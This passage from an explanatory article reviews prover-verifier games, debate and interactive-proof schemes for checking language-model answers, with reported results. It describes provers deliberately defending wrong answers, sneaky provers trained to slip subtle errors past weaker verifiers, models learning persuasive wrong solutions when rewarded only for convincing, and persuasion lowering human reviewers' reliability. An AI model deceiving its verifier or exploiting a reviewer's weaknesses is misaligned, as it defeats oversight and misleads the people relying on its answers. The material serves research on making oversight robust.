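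If the solver was wrong and the four scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the rewards are −2, −2, −0.45 and −1.34. The most convincing defence of the wrong answer receives a lower reward than the mildly convincing one, but both receive higher rewards than the two the verifier found unconvincing. Training therefore still discourages the translator from exposing the solver's mistakes.

The solver and translators were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat (2023), and the verifiers were versions of the smaller Qwen2-1.5B (2024). Kim and Lee used 16,000 grade-school problems for training and another 1,024 for testing.

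| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6 |
| Trained solver | 57.0 |
| Solver's solutions after translation | 56.9 |
| Single prover trained as in the 2024 game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. But copying an answer is easier than making a solution easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured. They also observed that the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to find convincing errors, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool.

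The comparison with 22.3% probably overstates the benefit of separating the roles. The single prover had to write its proof without working through the problem first, which Kim and Lee mention as another possible cause of its low accuracy. The verifier may also have barely needed the translations. Qwen2 is a year newer than Llama 2, so the smaller model was not necessarily worse at arithmetic.

### Answering only when the argument survives

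A system can also use the conversations between untrained models that Sedoc and colleagues studied to decide whether to answer. It reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it under questioning, because a change is a sign of uncertainty. Otherwise it abstains, and the user can take the question to a stronger model or a person.

Sedoc and colleagues state that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs "do not transfer" to this protocol, because the prover may defend a mistake persuasively and the verifier may miss it. They measure coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and precision, the share of those answers that are right. The table compares methods on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the answering model for every method.

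| Method | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet questions itself | 63 | 83.9 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier | 77 | 84.2 | About 3 |
| Haiku, told to challenge by default | 65 | 89.9 | About 6 |
| Self-consistency | 72 | 91.5 | 8 |
| Debate between three copies | 95 | 85.7 | 9 |
| Reflexion | 93 | 82.6 | Up to 5 |

In self-consistency, the model answers the same question eight times, and the system gives an answer only if all eight replies agree. In this version of debate, copies of the model revise their answers after seeing each other's, and the system gives an answer if they then agree. In Reflexion, the model criticises its own answer, and the system reports the answer if it stays the same.

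Self-consistency beat the stricter form of deliberation on coverage and precision. The main advantage of deliberation is that the basic version needs only about three calls. A fairer comparison would limit self-consistency to three samples as well.

The two methods catch different mistakes. All eight samples agreed on 142 questions, and 130 of those answers were right. The stricter verifier accepted the prover's answer on 107 of these questions, and self-consistency was right on 96.3% of them. On the 35 questions where the verifier did not accept the prover's answer, self-consistency was right 77.1% of the time. Requiring both agreement among all eight samples and the verifier's acceptance would have removed 8 of the 12 unanimous wrong answers, but also 27 correct ones.

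The exact figures may be unreliable, because an appendix reports a coverage of 54.5% and a precision of 93.5% for the standard protocol, while the main results report 77% and 84.2%.

High precision can also make a verifier look more useful than it is. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as prover and a small Gemini model as verifier, 97.3% of the answers the verifier accepted were right, but so were 90.7% of the answers it did not accept. The system withheld 43% of its answers to raise precision about three points above the prover's overall accuracy of 94.4%.

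### How often wrong answers get through

Precision depends on how often the prover is right. Zhang and colleagues separate the verifier's accuracy from the prover's by counting how often the verifier accepted right first answers and how often it accepted wrong ones. These counts give average versions of the completeness and soundness errors.

On GPQA Diamond, in the appendix run, Haiku accepted 101 of Sonnet's 151 right answers and 7 of its 47 wrong ones. The error rates are 0.33 on right answers and 0.15 on wrong ones, for a total of 0.48. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 24 of Sonnet's 96 right answers and 134 of its 417 wrong ones, for a total of 1.07, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, the total on the same exam was 0.63. A low soundness error on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of a low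 error on a harder set, even with the same two models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberate deception. They told Sonnet the right answers to GPQA Diamond and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers, or 6.1%. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1%. The difference could be due to chance.

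Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, but this doesn't mean that lies are easier to catch, because the honest mistakes came from questions Sonnet found hard, while the deliberate ones covered the whole set, including questions Haiku may have been able to answer itself. Sonnet was also only following instructions, whereas a prover trained against Haiku could learn which arguments Haiku tends to accept.

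### People who make mistakes

Zhang and colleagues also ask when a person could question a model and still have a proved limit on false acceptance. People misread things and get tired, so the analysis can't assume that they carry out every check correctly. It needs two numbers for each check:

- q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
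- c is a lower limit on the chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

Both limits have to hold whatever the prover does and whatever has happened in earlier rounds. Even if every human mistake helps the prover, a false claim then passes with probability at most

p = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by p after each passed check. If they want at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, they accept once the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. They reject the claim if a check fails or if the score doesn't reach 20 within a fixed number of rounds.

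When the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/p with probability at most p, and otherwise ends the review. The score therefore can't grow on average, and because it starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The rounds need not be independent, because each check's limit p holds whatever happened in earlier rounds. The argument covers every prover strategy, including those that adapt to the person's questions.

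This bound still holds when a trained verifier repeats the same error every time, but such errors make it hard to apply. If a reviewer always misreads one kind of evidence, c is 0 for checks of that evidence, and passing them adds nothing to the score.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model claims that C is the product of two 20-by-20 matrices, A and B. The person picks a random vector t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. If C is wrong, the results match at most half the time, so q is 1/2. With c at about 0.99, the score is about 15 after four passed checks and 31 after five, so five are enough. Five checks accept a true claim at least 91% of the time if the model also answers adequately 99% of the time. A sixth would lower that guarantee below 90%.

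A person could settle the question in one step by multiplying the tables directly, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the person would do this correctly only 93.8% of the time, which allows a false-acceptance rate of up to 6.2%. With half the assumed difficulty, the single check also meets both targets. The advantage of small checks in this example therefore depends on figures for human reliability that were assumed rather than measured.

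Small checks work poorly when an error is confined to one place. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and an organiser checks one at random in each round. A schedule with one conflict passes each round 99% of the time. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability 0.9, the score needs 332 passes to reach 20. The chance of making no mistakes in 332 checks is less than one in a trillion, so the method can no longer guarantee that a good schedule will be accepted. The PCP theorem solves this problem for formal claims by spreading any error over many constraints, but a conference organiser would find those constraints hard to interpret.

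The organiser may also want to follow up on suspicious entries, which lets the model's answers influence the questions. The bound still holds if each round has a fixed chance of being a random check, but if that chance is 1 in 5, the number of passes needed rises from 332 to 1,663.

Zhang and colleagues tested only language models, so they have no data on human reviewers. Measuring c would be difficult. An average laboratory success rate is not enough, because c has to hold even when the prover presents accurate information in a deliberately confusing way.

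### Persuasion

A persuasive prover can make the person less reliable, so that the theorem's condition no longer holds and the bound no longer applies. In the example with the tables, suppose the reviewer assumes that c is 0.99, but the prover's way of presenting the numbers lowers it to 0.8. If every mistake lets a false claim pass, each check now misses it 60% of the time. The chance of passing all five is then 7.8%, above the guaranteed limit of 5%. If c falls to 0.5, the chance is 24%.

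Persuasion experiments show how much a model can sway people who have no prescribed checks to follow. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to quiz questions. On their own, people were right 70.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. If the model argued for right and wrong answers equally often, average accuracy would be 68.8%, so its advice would not help overall. People did become harder to mislead during the quiz, as their agreement with the model's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question.

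In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) chose science and logic questions that students answered correctly only about half the time. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 argued against each student's answer to a question the student was unsure about. It changed the student's mind in 82% of cases when its own answer was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could be due to chance. A student's acceptance of an argument was therefore almost no evidence that the argument was true.

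Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people learned to distrust a model that was always wrong only if they were told the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, the model persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for a model that had always been right. Without feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. Someone who needs a proof usually has no such feedback, because they do not know the answer.

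Like Haiku on Humanity's Last Exam, these students were judging arguments about questions they could hardly answer themselves. People did better in the quiz, where they knew more, agreeing with Claude 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. A weak verifier can succeed with less knowledge than the prover, but it needs some independent way to test the prover's claims.

### Rewarding a model for misleading others

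Many prover-verifier games train a model to deceive a weaker one, and this training can work. Cheng and You (2025) found in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* that reinforcement learning made even small language models significantly more persuasive.

A verifier has to encounter deception in training to learn to resist it, as Anil and colleagues' experiment with purely cooperative provers showed. But training against a deceptive prover also produces a model that is good at deceiving. In the 2024 game, the helpful and sneaky provers were the same network with different instructions, so deploying the helpful one would also mean deploying the sneaky one. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds, from obvious nonsense to a single wrong step in an otherwise sound solution. In a pilot study, ten people became worse at spotting these errors, but they judged the rounds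 in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

Developers could train the sneaky prover as a separate network and delete it afterwards. This is feasible, since Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to test their verifiers. Deleting the sneaky prover would not remove what the helpful prover has learned about being convincing, so the exact form of the helpful prover's reward matters. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, it learned to write persuasive wrong solutions, and they stopped each round once the prover's accuracy had fallen below 20%. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally delayed this fall in accuracy, but the pilot study found no significant improvement in people's ability to check the results.

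Including correctness in the reward prevents this collapse during training, where the answers are known. Kirchner and colleagues also worry that pressure on a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions. A separate translator reduces this risk because the solver is never rewarded for looking convincing. The translator is still rewarded for it, however, and Kim and Lee note in their proof that when the solver is wrong, even the faithful translator is trying to trick the verifier.

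Self-proving models avoid this conflict because their verifier has been proven sound. When the reader is a human or a language model, a prover can become more convincing by proving more correct answers or by exploiting the reader's weaknesses. Developers can't tell which has happened from higher acceptance rates alone, so they have to keep testing the reader on claims they know from another source to be true or false.
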